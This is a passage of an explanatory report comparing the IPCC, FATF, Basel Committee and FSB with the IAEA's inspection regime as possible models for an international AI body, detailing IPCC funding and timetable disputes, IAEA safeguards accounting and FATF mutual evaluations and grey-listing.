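# Small-secretariat international bodies that rely on national agencies, from the IPCC to the FATF, as models for an AI body

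## What are these bodies, and how do they differ from an inspectorate?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) have worldwide tasks but only a few dozen permanent staff each. The IPCC assesses the state of climate science. The FATF sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and rates how well countries meet them. The Basel Committee writes standards for bank regulation, above all on how much capital banks must hold, and the FSB looks for weaknesses in the financial system as a whole. The permanent staff of each body, called its secretariat, organise meetings, draft papers and support the member states' experts. Most of the work falls to officials in central banks, ministries and supervisory agencies, or in the IPCC's case to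 scientists at universities and research institutes. Their usual employers keep paying them while they do it.

These four are network bodies, which are international bodies with a small secretariat. National agencies do and pay for their substantive work. An inspectorate is an international body whose own staff have a legal right to enter sites, take measurements and check what states declare. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that governments do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA costs many times as much to run as any of the four network bodies.

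### The four network bodies

The Basel Committee, the first of these bodies, was set up after a bank failure. In June 1974 the West German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt during the business day, after its trading partners had paid their side of currency deals but before they had received the dollars due in return. According to the committee's own history, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a group of large industrial economies, set up a standing committee on banking supervision by the end of that year. One early aim was to ensure that no bank with offices in several countries escaped supervision altogether. The members today are 45 central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, which include both states and territories with their own financial rules, such as Hong Kong. The list in the committee's *Organisation and governance* still includes Russia's central bank,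 with a note about its suspension from all meetings and services of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the bank owned by central banks that houses the committee.

The committee's main product is standards. The first well-known one, the Basel Capital Accord of 1988, called on banks to hold, by the end of 1992, capital worth at least 8% of their assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, such decisions have no legal force. Members promise to write the standards into their own law by a deadline the committee sets, and to let other members review the result. A non-binding standard therefore describes what national rules should contain, and a bank has to obey it only once its country's legislature or regulator has adopted it. The 1988 accord still spread to virtually every country with internationally active banks, including many that had no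 seat on the committee. This does not show that they all adopted it faithfully. The Basel Committee's *RCAP* (Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme), which compares members' rules with the standards, dates only from 2012. The committee's secretariat consists mostly of secondees, who are officials on temporary loan from national agencies that continue to employ them.

The IPCC followed in 1988. Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set it up to give governments regular assessments of what scientists knew about climate change, its effects and the options for dealing with it. According to the IPCC (2024), it has 195 members, and any member country of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part. Hundreds of volunteer scientists assess the published literature for the panel, which does no research of its own, and they use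 a fixed vocabulary to show how certain each finding is. Government representatives take the major decisions in plenary sessions.

IPCC reports describe the consequences of different courses of action but do not recommend one, so they contain no instructions for states to obey, although negotiators at UN climate conferences use them as a basis for their talks. The IPCC product closest to a standard is its set of guidelines for the greenhouse gas inventories that states compile under the UN climate convention.

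IPCC authors' labour is an in-kind contribution, meaning work, staff or services supplied without payment, which usually do not appear in the receiving body's accounts. According to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*, the authors' own institutions support them, and their governments typically cover the travel. When the United States announced in January 2026 that it would leave the IPCC, there was no exit procedure to follow. A government leaves by no longer attending meetings, nominating authors or paying, and the US government had already stopped all three during 2025.

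The leaders of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, created the FATF as a task force on money laundering at their Paris summit in July 1989, because they were alarmed at the scale of drug trafficking. Eight more countries were invited to join, partly for their expertise, according to the task force's first report (FATF, 1990). The report also contained forty recommendations on how governments should change their laws, use banks to detect dirty money and cooperate across borders. The FATF's remit has since widened to include the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. Governments treated the task force as temporary for thirty years, until ministers made its mandate open-ended from 2020.

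The FATF currently has 40 members, according to the Austrian Ministry of Finance's *Financial Action Task Force*. Two are regional organisations, the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council, and one, Russia, is suspended. Nine FATF-style regional bodies apply the same standards to non-member states, bringing the whole network to more than 200 jurisdictions (FATF, 2026). Members commit to carrying out the FATF's recommendations in full and to undergoing peer review, in which officials from other states assess one state's rules or practice. The FATF's version of peer review, the mutual evaluation, rates both a state's laws and how well they work, and the FATF publishes the report. Under the FATF's *Mandate* (2019), none of this creates any legal right or obligation.

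The FSB is the youngest of the four. The leaders of the G20, a group of the largest economies, set it up in April 2009, during the global financial crisis, to succeed the Financial Stability Forum. Banking, insurance and securities each have their own international standard-setters, and part of the FSB's job is to watch for gaps and overlaps between them. It has 70 member institutions (FSB, 2026), including finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 25 jurisdictions, as well as international organisations and standard-setters such as the Basel Committee. It issues non-binding reports, principles and recommendations. Its secretariat of up to 40 people works in BIS offices, and the BIS also supplies free computing, accounting and personnel services. These are also in-kind contributions, and the FSB leaves them out of its statement of expenses.

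All four bodies decide by consensus, which gives a determined member considerable power to delay a text it dislikes. They differ in what they assess. The IPCC assesses the research literature, and thousands of outside specialists comment on its drafts, but it does not assess its members' climate policies. The FATF and the Basel Committee do assess their own members, and may have to tell a government that its laws fall short while that government's officials are in the room.

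### How IAEA safeguards work

The IAEA grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953 and was founded in 1957 to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to ensure, as far as it could, that nobody turned that use to military ends. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 expanded the second task. A state that joins the treaty without nuclear weapons must sign an agreement with the IAEA that puts all its nuclear material under safeguards, the agency's name for its system of checks. Inspectors check the state's records of this material against their own measurements.

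The state goes first. It gives the agency the design of each nuclear facility and a list of the material there, and afterwards it reports each change, such as a delivery of uranium or a shipment of finished fuel. From these reports the agency can work out how much material ought to be on hand, and compare that with what a periodic stocktaking finds:

$$\text{MUF} = (B + R - S) - E$$

Here $B$ is the amount at the previous stocktaking, $R$ is the amount received since then, $S$ is the amount removed since then, and $E$ is the amount found now. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". Suppose a fuel plant began the year with 500 kg of uranium, received 200 kg and shipped 180 kg. According to its records, it should have 520 kg. If the stocktaking finds 518 kg, the MUF is 2 kg.

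In a plant that handles powders and liquids, the gap is almost never exactly zero, because every measurement carries some error and some material sticks in the pipes. The agency needs to know whether the gap is larger than these effects can explain. It also compares the gap with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or an amount of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

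So far every number has come from the state, which could falsify its records carefully enough that they still balance, so inspectors visit to check. They count fuel assemblies, check serial numbers, weigh containers, measure the material's radiation, and send samples to the agency's laboratories near Vienna. They may also wipe surfaces with cloths to collect dust. Afina and Lewis (2023) stress in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* that this method relies heavily on physics, because weapons need special materials whose signatures are so distinctive that even the smallest traces can expose secret work.

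Inspectors use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. A seal on a storage cask shows the next inspector whether anybody has opened it, although it does not prevent them from doing so. A camera over a storage pond shows whether anybody has moved fuel that is supposed to stay there. If the seal is intact and the recording shows no movement of fuel, the inspector does not have to measure everything again.

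When the agency finds a discrepancy, it first asks the state to explain. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, or if the state turns inspectors away, the director general reports to the agency's Board of Governors, which is made up of 35 member states. The board can find the state in non-compliance and refer the case to the UN Security Council. The agency can do little else except withdraw its assistance and suspend the state's membership privileges.

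Afina and Lewis call the agency's record extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. Inspectors were visiting Iraq at the time and checking the material it had declared, while the government ran a secret weapons programme at undeclared sites. A right to inspect only declared material is little use against a state that hides some of its activity. In 1997 the agency approved a model Additional Protocol that gives inspectors access to more places and information, but each state chooses whether to sign one.

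### The two designs side by side

| | Network bodies | Inspectorate (IAEA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gathers the evidence? | Volunteer scientists at the IPCC; elsewhere, officials of member states, who rely heavily on what the state under review gives them | The state declares its material, then the agency's own inspectors count and measure it |
| Who pays? | National agencies and research institutions pay the people who do the work; members or a host such as the BIS pay for the secretariat | Member states fund the agency, and the agency pays the inspectors |
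| What right of access exists? | None in law; members of the financial bodies promise to undergo reviews | A treaty right to inspect declared nuclear material, with wider access where the state has an Additional Protocol |
| What follows a bad finding? | Publication and pressure from other members; at the FATF, also a place on a public list and action by other states | A report to the board, which may refer the case to the Security Council |

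Some of these contrasts are weaker in practice. Both designs start from a self-report, a state's own statement of its holdings, rules or conduct, and the IAEA depends on the accounts that states keep for it. Network bodies also visit states. The FATF removed Algeria and Namibia from its list of states under increased monitoring in June 2026 after on-site visits. But states admit the FATF's visitors under a commitment that has no legal force, and the visitors mostly interview officials and bankers and read what those people show them. Verification means checking a self-report against evidence that the reporting state does not control, and an inspector with her own instruments can do far more of this than the FATF's visitors can.

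A finding can also hurt a country without having legal force. When the FATF updated its lists on October 30, 2026, it continued to call for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and for a milder measure, enhanced due diligence (closer scrutiny of customers and payments), in dealings with Burma. According to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), the US Treasury's financial crimes unit told American financial institutions to consider the FATF's stance when reviewing their obligations and procedures. A Security Council referral has legal weight, but it can end in a veto. It seems, then, that an inspectorate mainly gives governments better evidence, and only sometimes a heavier penalty.

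The evidence a body needs for a credible finding, one that other states would be justified in acting on, depends on the task. A body doesn't need a right of entry to read published papers or compare a country's banking law with an agreed text. Checking whether supervisors enforce that law is harder, because much of the evidence is in the files of the state under review, and it is harder still when that state has something to hide.

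People who want an international body for artificial intelligence have drawn on both designs. By mid-2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had proposed an agency like the IAEA, and Afina and Lewis answered that the IPCC was a better model. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of case studies on such institutions, shifted attention from which institution to copy to which functions somebody has to perform. That approach seems more useful, and it suits the older bodies just as well. The question is then which of those functions a body with a small secretariat can perform credibly.

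## How does the IPCC produce a global assessment on a small trust fund?

Assessing published research needs no inspectors, but it takes a lot of work. The IPCC has completed six assessments, the first in 1990 and the latest in 2023, and is partway through a seventh. Each has three long reports by separate working groups, on the physical science (Working Group I), the effects of climate change and how people can adapt to them (Working Group II), and ways of cutting emissions (Working Group III), followed by a shorter synthesis report. In 2025, with the seventh assessment under way, the panel spent only CHF 6.9 million from the IPCC Trust Fund, which covers its own bills. The figure is so low because others pay for most of the work.

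### From the outline to the approved summary

A report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft a chapter outline. Governments then agree on the outline in a plenary session. For the seventh assessment, the experts met in Kuala Lumpur in December 2024, and governments agreed on all three outlines in Hangzhou in February 2025. The host country normally provides the meeting halls. The trust fund covers travel for people from developing countries and "economies in transition" (mostly former communist states), and governments or employers pay for everyone else.

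Next, governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The working group's bureau, a committee of elected scientists, chooses among the nominees and has to balance expertise against region and gender. For the sixth assessment, the bureaus chose 721 people in 2018, and with later additions the three published reports listed 234, 270 and 278 authors. For the seventh, they chose 664 people from 111 countries in August 2025, out of 3,771 nominees. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026), a record of the panel's March 2026 meeting in Bangkok, Russia complained that the selection had been unfair to it and wanted governments' recommendations to carry more weight.

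The authors volunteer hundreds of hours, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. Each working group has a technical support unit, an office of scientists and managers who organise author meetings, circulate drafts and track comments. Governments pay for these offices. IPCC (2025), a budget paper for the panel's session in Lima, lists China and France as hosts for Working Group I, the Netherlands and Singapore for Working Group II, and Malaysia, the United States and Germany for Working Group III. Japan and Pakistan host the unit for the task force that writes the guidelines on national greenhouse gas inventories. In 2024, according to the same paper, Japan sent CHF 990,930 for the inventories unit, which passed through the IPCC's books without counting as a contribution. That is four times what Japan gave to the trust fund that year,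 and more than any country except the United States gave.

The secretariat in Geneva coordinates all this. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) houses it and pays the salary of its head, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) pays the deputy. The trust fund covers the rest of the secretariat's costs, budgeted at about CHF 3.2 million for 2026. That includes CHF 300,000 a year for some administrative services that the WMO used to provide free.

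Each report's authors meet about four times and write several drafts. Outside experts review the first full draft. Experts and governments review the second, along with an early version of the summary for policymakers, a document of a few dozen pages that most readers will see instead of the report. Only governments review the final version. The authors must answer every comment in writing, and review editors check that they do. In the sixth assessment, the three reports received 78,007, 62,418 and 59,212 comments, about 200,000 in all, or roughly 250 for each listed author. Expert reviewers work unpaid too, and ministries pay for the government reviews.

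In the last step, government delegates meet in a plenary session to approve the summary line by line. Each sentence goes up on a screen, any delegate may object or propose a change, and the authors in the room say whether the new wording still agrees with their chapter. The chair moves on once no government objects. The underlying report can run to more than two thousand pages. Governments "accept" it as a whole, meaning that they consider it comprehensive and balanced but have not discussed each line.

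### Does government approval dilute the science?

Some people who have been through an approval session think governments weaken the summary. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who co-led the fifth assessment's chapter on international cooperation, published a letter to the organisers after the Berlin session in April 2014. He wrote that governments approved his part of the summary only after removing almost 75% of the text, including anything that made any government uncomfortable. He suggested that "summary by policymakers" would be a more accurate title than "summary for policymakers". At the same session, delegates removed charts of emissions growth in countries grouped by income, because several governments feared that others would use the grouping against them in the climate negotiations.

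Stavins complained that governments deleted material. He did not accuse them of inserting falsehoods, which is hard to do because the authors can refuse a sentence that contradicts their chapter. Delegates can still block sentences, so the errors in an approved summary should mostly be omissions and vague wording. The deleted charts stayed in the full report, but most ministers and journalists would not look for them there, and somebody who read only the 2014 summary would have learned much less about whose emissions were rising.

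Defenders of the procedure reply that approval commits governments to the findings. A negotiator at a UN climate conference can't easily dispute a sentence that a colleague from the same ministry approved a few months earlier. There is some evidence that this works. Keating (2026), in *Q&A*, notes that the fifth assessment has been credited with informing the temperature goal of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty.

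Some evidence also suggests that the commitment is weak. In October 2018 governments approved a special report on warming of 1.5°C. Two months later Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the annual climate conference "welcome" it, agreeing only to "note" it. The US government had already said that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings.

On balance, the reply seems right about the summaries. Approval removes some content, which is still available elsewhere, and makes the remaining sentences unusually hard for a government to disown in public, even if it can decline to act on them. But the reply omits that governments used to vetting sentences may want to vet other things too. In Bangkok, Working Group I had attached the proceedings of a workshop on tipping points (thresholds beyond which a part of the climate system changes abruptly) to a routine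 progress report. Saudi Arabia, supported by India, demanded that the proceedings be deleted and said that annexing them would require line-by-line approval. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the panel's legal officer explained that progress reports are not IPCC products and imply no endorsement. Saudi Arabia still objected, and the chair moved on without the panel formally noting the report, as it usually does.

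### What the trust fund pays for

Much of the fund pays for people from poorer countries to travel to meetings. The IPCC budgets CHF 4,000 per journey. IPCC's *Cost implications of extending additional Trust Fund support* (2025) lists 120 journeys for a plenary session, at a total cost of CHF 480,000, which allows one delegate for each developing country or economy in transition. The session itself costs another CHF 70,000 a day. The fund also pays for travel to author meetings, with 130 journeys for a single meeting of Working Group II. In the proposed 2026 budget, these journeys cost about CHF 5.5 million out of 12.1 million, well above the cost of the secretariat.

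Approval sessions often run into the night and split into parallel groups. Rich countries send teams, but a lone delegate cannot follow two groups at once or hand over to a colleague to sleep. At members' request, the secretariat estimated that paying for a second delegate would cost CHF 2.9 million over 2026 to 2029 for approval sessions alone, or CHF 4.3 million for all plenary sessions.

The fund cannot afford this, because payment is voluntary and few members pay much. Contributions in 2024 came to CHF 5.3 million, of which the United States gave 1.4 million, or 27%. It has given about 30% of all the money since 1989. Saudi Arabia had paid a total of CHF 16,500 by mid-2025, none of it after 2009, and India does not appear on the list of contributors. China's total was about CHF 285,000, though it also hosts a support unit and hosted the Hangzhou session. A member's say in the panel doesn't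 depend on what it pays or hosts.

The fund was already shrinking before the American money stopped. It spent more than it received in 2024, and the gap grew in 2025, when contributions were CHF 3.8 million and spending was CHF 6.9 million. The balance fell that year from CHF 17.8 million to CHF 14.7 million, according to preliminary figures in IPCC (2026), a fundraising paper the secretariat presented in Bangkok. Actual spending is usually well below budget (the revised budget for 2025 was CHF 10.4 million), and the secretariat allowed for this in its projections to 2029. It calculated what would happen if contributions stayed at CHF 3.8 million a year, and what members would have to pay to finish the seventh assessment with CHF 5 million left, enough to wind up the organisation in an orderly way.

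| Level of spending | Total spending, 2026–2029 | Balance if contributions stay at CHF 3.8m a year | Yearly contributions needed to finish with CHF 5m in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | CHF 32.9m | Nothing left by the end of 2028 | CHF 5.8m |
| Significant cuts | CHF 26.2m | CHF 3.7m at the end of 2029 | CHF 4.1m |
| Severe cuts | CHF 17.4m | CHF 12.5m at the end of 2029 | CHF 1.9m |

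In the first row, business as usual means spending CHF 8.8 million in 2026, 9.8 million in 2027 and 7.6 million in 2028. With annual income of 3.8 million, the balance falls from 14.7 million to 9.7 million after the first year and 3.7 million after the second. It runs out at the end of 2028, before the synthesis report is due.

These are small sums for governments. An extra CHF 2 million a year from all 195 members together would fund the panel to the end of the cycle, but leave too little to start another. The cuts would be harder to manage. Under "significant cuts", many author meetings move online from 2027. Under "severe cuts", all meetings move online, and the panel also gives up science editing, translation and printing. The severe cuts save nearly half of the money, largely by no longer flying in people from poorer countries. Kenya's delegate said in Bangkok that their broad participation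 is essential to the legitimacy of the process, and it is hard to see how governments could claim ownership of a text if a large share of them had been unable to follow the discussion.

### How a dispute about dates blocked the budget

The United States began withdrawing almost a year before the announcement of January 2026. Its delegation stayed away from the Hangzhou session in February 2025, and by 30 June the government had paid nothing for that year. Contributions for 2025 were about CHF 1.5 million lower than in 2024, almost exactly the amount the United States had paid in 2024. Even with that money, the fund would have spent about CHF 1.7 million more than it received. However, Inside Climate News reported that about 50 authors and reviewers from the United States were still taking part in the spring of 2026.

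The panel had survived a similar loss in 2017, when the United States paid nothing after contributing nearly CHF 2 million the year before. In 2018 France pledged CHF 4.7 million over several years and Denmark CHF 1.5 million, and American payments gradually resumed. By the spring of 2026, the panel had received no pledges on that scale. In Bangkok, South Korea promised to double its contribution and Sweden to raise its own by 150%. Based on their 2025 payments, these increases would add about CHF 250,000 a year. The Netherlands suggested that members could use the UN's scale of assessments, which sets each country's dues according to its means, as a guide to what they give.

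Meanwhile, governments disagreed about when to publish the seventh assessment's three working group reports. In Istanbul in January 2024, they had agreed to publish the synthesis report in 2029 but left these dates open. Many developed countries, the small island states and the group of least developed countries wanted all three reports out in time for the second "global stocktake", a review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that ends at the climate conference in late 2028 and is meant to guide countries' next targets. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya resisted, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026).

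There are good reasons to go slower. A developing country with a handful of climate officials cannot review two long drafts at once while also preparing for UN negotiations, and a rushed schedule leaves less time to include research from such countries in the reports. India also pointed out that even if the panel finished the current reports in 2027, the next assessment's reports could not be ready for the third stocktake in 2033. Assessments take about seven years and stocktakes come every five. A task group tried to reconcile the two cycles during the sixth assessment but ended in deadlock (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*).

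There are two reasons not to take the argument entirely at face value. The least developed countries have the fewest officials to spare, yet as a group they wanted the earlier dates. And when the working groups' co-chairs offered longer review periods and more time between approval sessions in Lima in October 2025, the opponents did not change their position. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* reports that Russia objected there that aligning the panel's work with the UN climate process would send a "negative signal". This suggests that the real issue for at least some governments was influence on the stocktake.

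Talks in Sofia and Hangzhou had already failed before the panel met in Lima. According to Climate Analytics (2025), most countries, rich and poor, supported the co-chairs' schedule in Lima, but IPCC chair Jim Skea fell back on having the panel adopt a budget for 2026 alone. This let authors keep meeting for another year without an agreed deadline.

That worked once, but it could not work indefinitely, because an IPCC budget is largely a list of meetings and so implies a timetable. For example, the secretariat's costing of second delegates placed the approval sessions for all three working group reports in 2028, the timing that governments were disputing. Accepting a budget with those sessions would have meant conceding the dates, so governments that opposed the early dates had reason to reject it, while those that wanted them had reason to reject a budget without the sessions. Since the panel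 decides by consensus, either side could hold up the whole budget, including the lines that nobody disputed.

Skea had left the timetable off the agenda for the March 2026 session in Bangkok because he saw no sign that governments would give way. Saudi Arabia warned that putting the matter off until October risked leaving the panel unable to approve the budget. Delegates added the item, argued over it for most of the week and closed it without a decision. They couldn't agree on the minutes of the previous three sessions either. Skea told Inside Climate News after the meeting that he had no "existential angst" about the money. At the climate talks in Bonn that summer, the secretariat reported that it had received only 19% of the approved budget for 2026, according to PINA, a Pacific news service.

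The October session in Addis Ababa was the last real chance to settle on dates in time for the stocktake. Delegates reduced seven options to four. All four put the Working Group I report in April or May 2028, so the disagreement was about the other two reports. Two options had both approved by October 2028, before the climate conference. The option closest to Saudi and Indian wishes had them approved in April and July 2029, and a compromise put one in September 2028 and the other in February 2029. The earliest and latest dates proposed for the last report were ten months apart. Even the earliest schedule would have delivered only the Working Group I report before the technical part of the stocktake closes in June 2028. On the Friday evening Skea suspended the session with neither a timetable nor a budget. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) counts this as the sixth failure in a row to agree on a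 timetable and quotes Skea calling it a "profound disappointment" in his closing remarks. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reports that authors working on the new reports published an open letter about the funding and the timetable in November.

At the end of 2026, the panel faced the threat of not being allowed to spend its money. It had begun the year with CHF 14.7 million, and the secretariat projected that most of it would remain at the end. But the secretariat may not use the money it holds without an agreed budget, as Fabrice Lambert, a delegate from Chile and a contributing author, explained. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the resumed session quotes him as saying that without one, everyday work in Geneva, author meetings and plenary sessions would all have suffered.

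Governments met again online from 1 December, and early on 4 December they agreed a partial budget for 2027. They again postponed talks on the timetable, this time to a session in Singapore in March. Skea, who by now was calling the situation "existential", described the outcome as a "severe compromise". The IPCC announced that work on all its planned reports could continue. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, told *Le Figaro* that this account was "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would continue under very difficult conditions (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

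The December session was also a small trial of the cheap, online IPCC described in the secretariat's scenarios. More than 30 African countries had written beforehand to warn of unreliable electricity and internet connections and inconvenient time zones. Hamid Abakar Souleymane, a negotiator from Chad, told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part. Those that did were deciding the budget of a fund that exists mainly to help such countries participate. When the panel meets in Singapore, about fifteen months will have passed since its authors' first joint meeting, and they will still have no deadline for their reports.

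## How does the FATF get states to change their laws?

FATF members grade each other, often harshly, whereas IPCC reports don't grade anyone. Governments that get bad grades from the FATF usually change their laws. The FATF can't fine a state or overrule its parliament, so it relies on detailed standards, on officials from other countries who check whether a state meets them, and on two public lists that banks and investors read.

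### What the assessors measure

The FATF's 40 Recommendations describe the laws and institutions a country should have. Under these, a country should make financing terrorism a crime (Recommendation 5) and require banks to establish who their customers are (Recommendation 10) and report suspicious transactions (Recommendation 20). Its authorities should be able to find out quickly which individual ultimately owns or controls a company, known as the "beneficial owner" (Recommendation 24). It should also have a financial intelligence unit, which collects the banks' reports and passes leads to the police (Recommendation 29). Each Recommendation is divided into criteria, and the assessors look for each criterion in the country's law.

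The FATF calls this part "technical compliance". A country can do well on it while enforcing very little, so since 2013 the FATF's method has also included 11 "immediate outcomes", which measure how well the system works. Two cover whether the authorities understand their country's risks and whether they help investigators abroad. Two cover supervision, one of financial firms and one of other businesses such as casinos, estate agents and law firms. Another covers whether criminals can hide behind companies and trusts. Three cover whether the police use financial intelligence, whether courts convict money launderers, and whether the state confiscates their money. The last three cover prosecuting people who finance terrorism, freezing terrorists' assets, and freezing assets linked to weapons of mass destruction.

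| | Each of the 40 Recommendations | Each of the 11 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best grade | Compliant: no shortcomings | High: achieved to a very large extent |
| Second | Largely compliant: minor shortcomings | Substantial: achieved to a large extent |
| Third | Partially compliant: moderate shortcomings | Moderate: achieved to some extent |
| Worst | Non-compliant: major shortcomings | Low: achieved barely or not at all |

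"Moderate" sounds better than it is. It is the third of four grades, and it means that the country needs major improvements.

### A mutual evaluation, step by step

Belgium and Malaysia were the first members to go through the FATF's current, fifth round of mutual evaluations, and Belgium's dates show how long an evaluation takes. The FATF's plenary, which brings together all its members, meets in February, June and October. According to the procedures in FATF (2024), it normally discusses two or three reports each time. A country whose report is scheduled for October must submit an account of its laws by 1 July of the previous year, so Belgium's was due in July 2024. In this self-report, the country cites the law that meets each criterion of the Recommendations. It also sends statistics and sample cases as evidence that its system works.

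Belgium had to show that it met FATF's standards and that its system was effective. FATF's *5th Round Procedures*, an earlier draft of the same rules, puts this burden on the country being assessed. An IAEA inspector has to find a discrepancy before a state has anything to explain, but FATF assessors can mark a country down simply because it has shown them too few convictions. This partly makes up for the assessors having no right to search for evidence themselves, though it helps less when a government hands over cases chosen to make it look good.

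The assessors are usually about half a dozen officials from other members, including lawyers, bank supervisors and people from the police or prosecution service. Under the draft procedures, the largest countries were expected to lend assessors at least nine times during the round. A country that lent too few would have to pay the FATF what its missing assessors would have cost. The secretariat coordinates the evaluation and has to support the team and the country impartially.

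The team spent three weeks in Belgium in January and February 2025. On these visits, the assessors interview ministries, police, prosecutors, supervisors, and selected banks and other businesses. The host government supplies an office and interpreters, and is supposed to keep listening devices out of the team's meetings. The assessors may ask for documents, which the government may redact.

The team then writes a draft report, and the country contests parts of it. Reviewers who were not on the team check the draft for quality and for consistency with earlier reports, since a country with a low grade will look for another that got a higher grade for a similar law. The team and the country spend several months trying to narrow their differences. Unresolved disputes go to a working group of members and then to the plenary, which adopted the Belgian report in October 2025.

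Even then, the report must go through another review before publication, in which the wider network of FATF-style regional bodies and other assessors can object to inconsistencies. Belgium's report came out on 16 December 2025, more than 17 months after its first submission was due. FATF's *Belgium's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) found the country's laws largely in line with the standards, after reforms since its previous evaluation in 2015. *FATF Gives Belgium Mixed Review* (2025), an article on the trade website MoneyLaundering.com, reports that Belgium was compliant or largely compliant with 33 Recommendations but received low marks for effectiveness.

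Belgium now has three years to carry out a "roadmap" of key recommended actions, after which experts from other members will judge its progress. This deadline is new. A country that misses it automatically faces further measures, which may include a public statement of concern, according to FATF (2022). The recommendations in each report are also more specific than before. The FATF now decides which countries to evaluate first based on their risks, the size of their economies and financial sectors, and the time since their last reports.

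The new round is also due to take six years, compared with an average of ten for earlier rounds (FATF 2022). The plenary meets three times a year and can consider two or three reports at each meeting, or 36 to 54 in six years. The FATF has 38 member countries, counting Russia, so the round would overrun if the plenary considered only two reports per meeting.

### How the two lists work

A bad evaluation can put a country on the grey list, the FATF's public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. The worst cases go on the black list, and the FATF calls for action against them. The founding members had decided against blacklists and hoped that peer pressure would be enough. They changed their minds after a decade, and in 2000 and 2001 the FATF publicly named 23 countries and territories. The present system of two lists dates from 2010.

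In the fourth round, a country with poor enough grades was automatically referred to a committee called the International Co-operation Review Group. The threshold was a grade of partially compliant or non-compliant on at least 20 of the 40 Recommendations, or a grade of low or moderate on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, with at least two graded low. The same thresholds applied to states outside the FATF, which the regional bodies evaluate. A referred country then had a year to fix the problems. If serious problems remained, the FATF agreed an action plan with the country, obtained a high-level political commitment from its government, and put it on the grey list. The FATF has since revised its criteria to concentrate on countries that pose the greatest risk to the international financial system.

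A country can make progress on most of what its evaluators asked for and still end up on the list. By February 2026, Kuwait had made significant progress on "the vast majority" of the actions recommended in its June 2024 report, according to FATF (2026), but the FATF listed it with three tasks outstanding. Kuwait had to press estate agents and dealers in precious metals to report suspicious deals, make its register of companies' owners accurate, and bring more money-laundering cases involving cash carried across its borders.

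To get off the list, a country has to complete its action plan and then host a visit to check that it has begun to apply the reforms and is likely to sustain them. Of the 22 jurisdictions on the list in June 2026, Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco had reached that stage, and the FATF removed all four on October 30. Monaco had been on the list for 28 months and the Democratic Republic of the Congo for four years.

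Some countries stay on the list much longer. Haiti, where gangs control much of the capital, has been on it since June 2021 and has missed every deadline in its plan. In June the FATF merely encouraged it to continue. The FATF was blunter with Vietnam, which it put on notice in October for reforming too slowly (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

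The FATF asks very little of other countries when it puts a state on its grey list. It only asks governments and firms to consider the information in its statement when they assess risks. It states explicitly that it is not calling for enhanced due diligence, and it discourages banks from cutting off whole classes of customers.

The FATF calls for stronger measures against countries on its black list, with enhanced due diligence for Burma and countermeasures for Iran and North Korea, such as refusing to let their banks open branches or restricting business with anybody there. Its October 2026 statement calls for four specific countermeasures against Iran, Newsroom America reports. The FATF has no authority over any bank, so it relies on governments here too. Recommendation 19 requires countries to make their financial institutions apply such measures when the FATF calls for them, and a government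 that ignored it would be rated lower in its own evaluation.

Banks also care about the grey list, largely because they fear their own regulators. In 2012 the British bank HSBC agreed to pay about $1.9 billion to the American authorities, partly because its controls had failed to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering money. A bank that does business in a grey-listed country has had official warning, so it will find it hard to plead ignorance if something goes wrong. Small countries' banks are especially exposed, because they need accounts with large foreign banks to make payments in dollars or euros. The large bank may earn little from such an account and can avoid the risk by closing it.

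Some governments also attach their own legal consequences to the grey list. The European Union keeps a separate list of high-risk countries, which draws heavily on the FATF's, and EU banks must apply enhanced due diligence to dealings with any country on it. A grey-listed country may therefore face stricter checks from EU banks even though the FATF expressly asked for none.

### South Africa, from evaluation to exit

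South Africa's case shows the whole sequence. A team led by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which carries out some evaluations of FATF members, visited in late 2019. The visit followed years of what South Africans call state capture, in which politically connected businesspeople gained influence over public companies, prosecutors and the tax service. The report, published in October 2021, rated South Africa partially compliant or non-compliant on 20 of the 40 Recommendations and moderate or low on all 11 outcomes. Either set of ratings was enough to trigger a referral.

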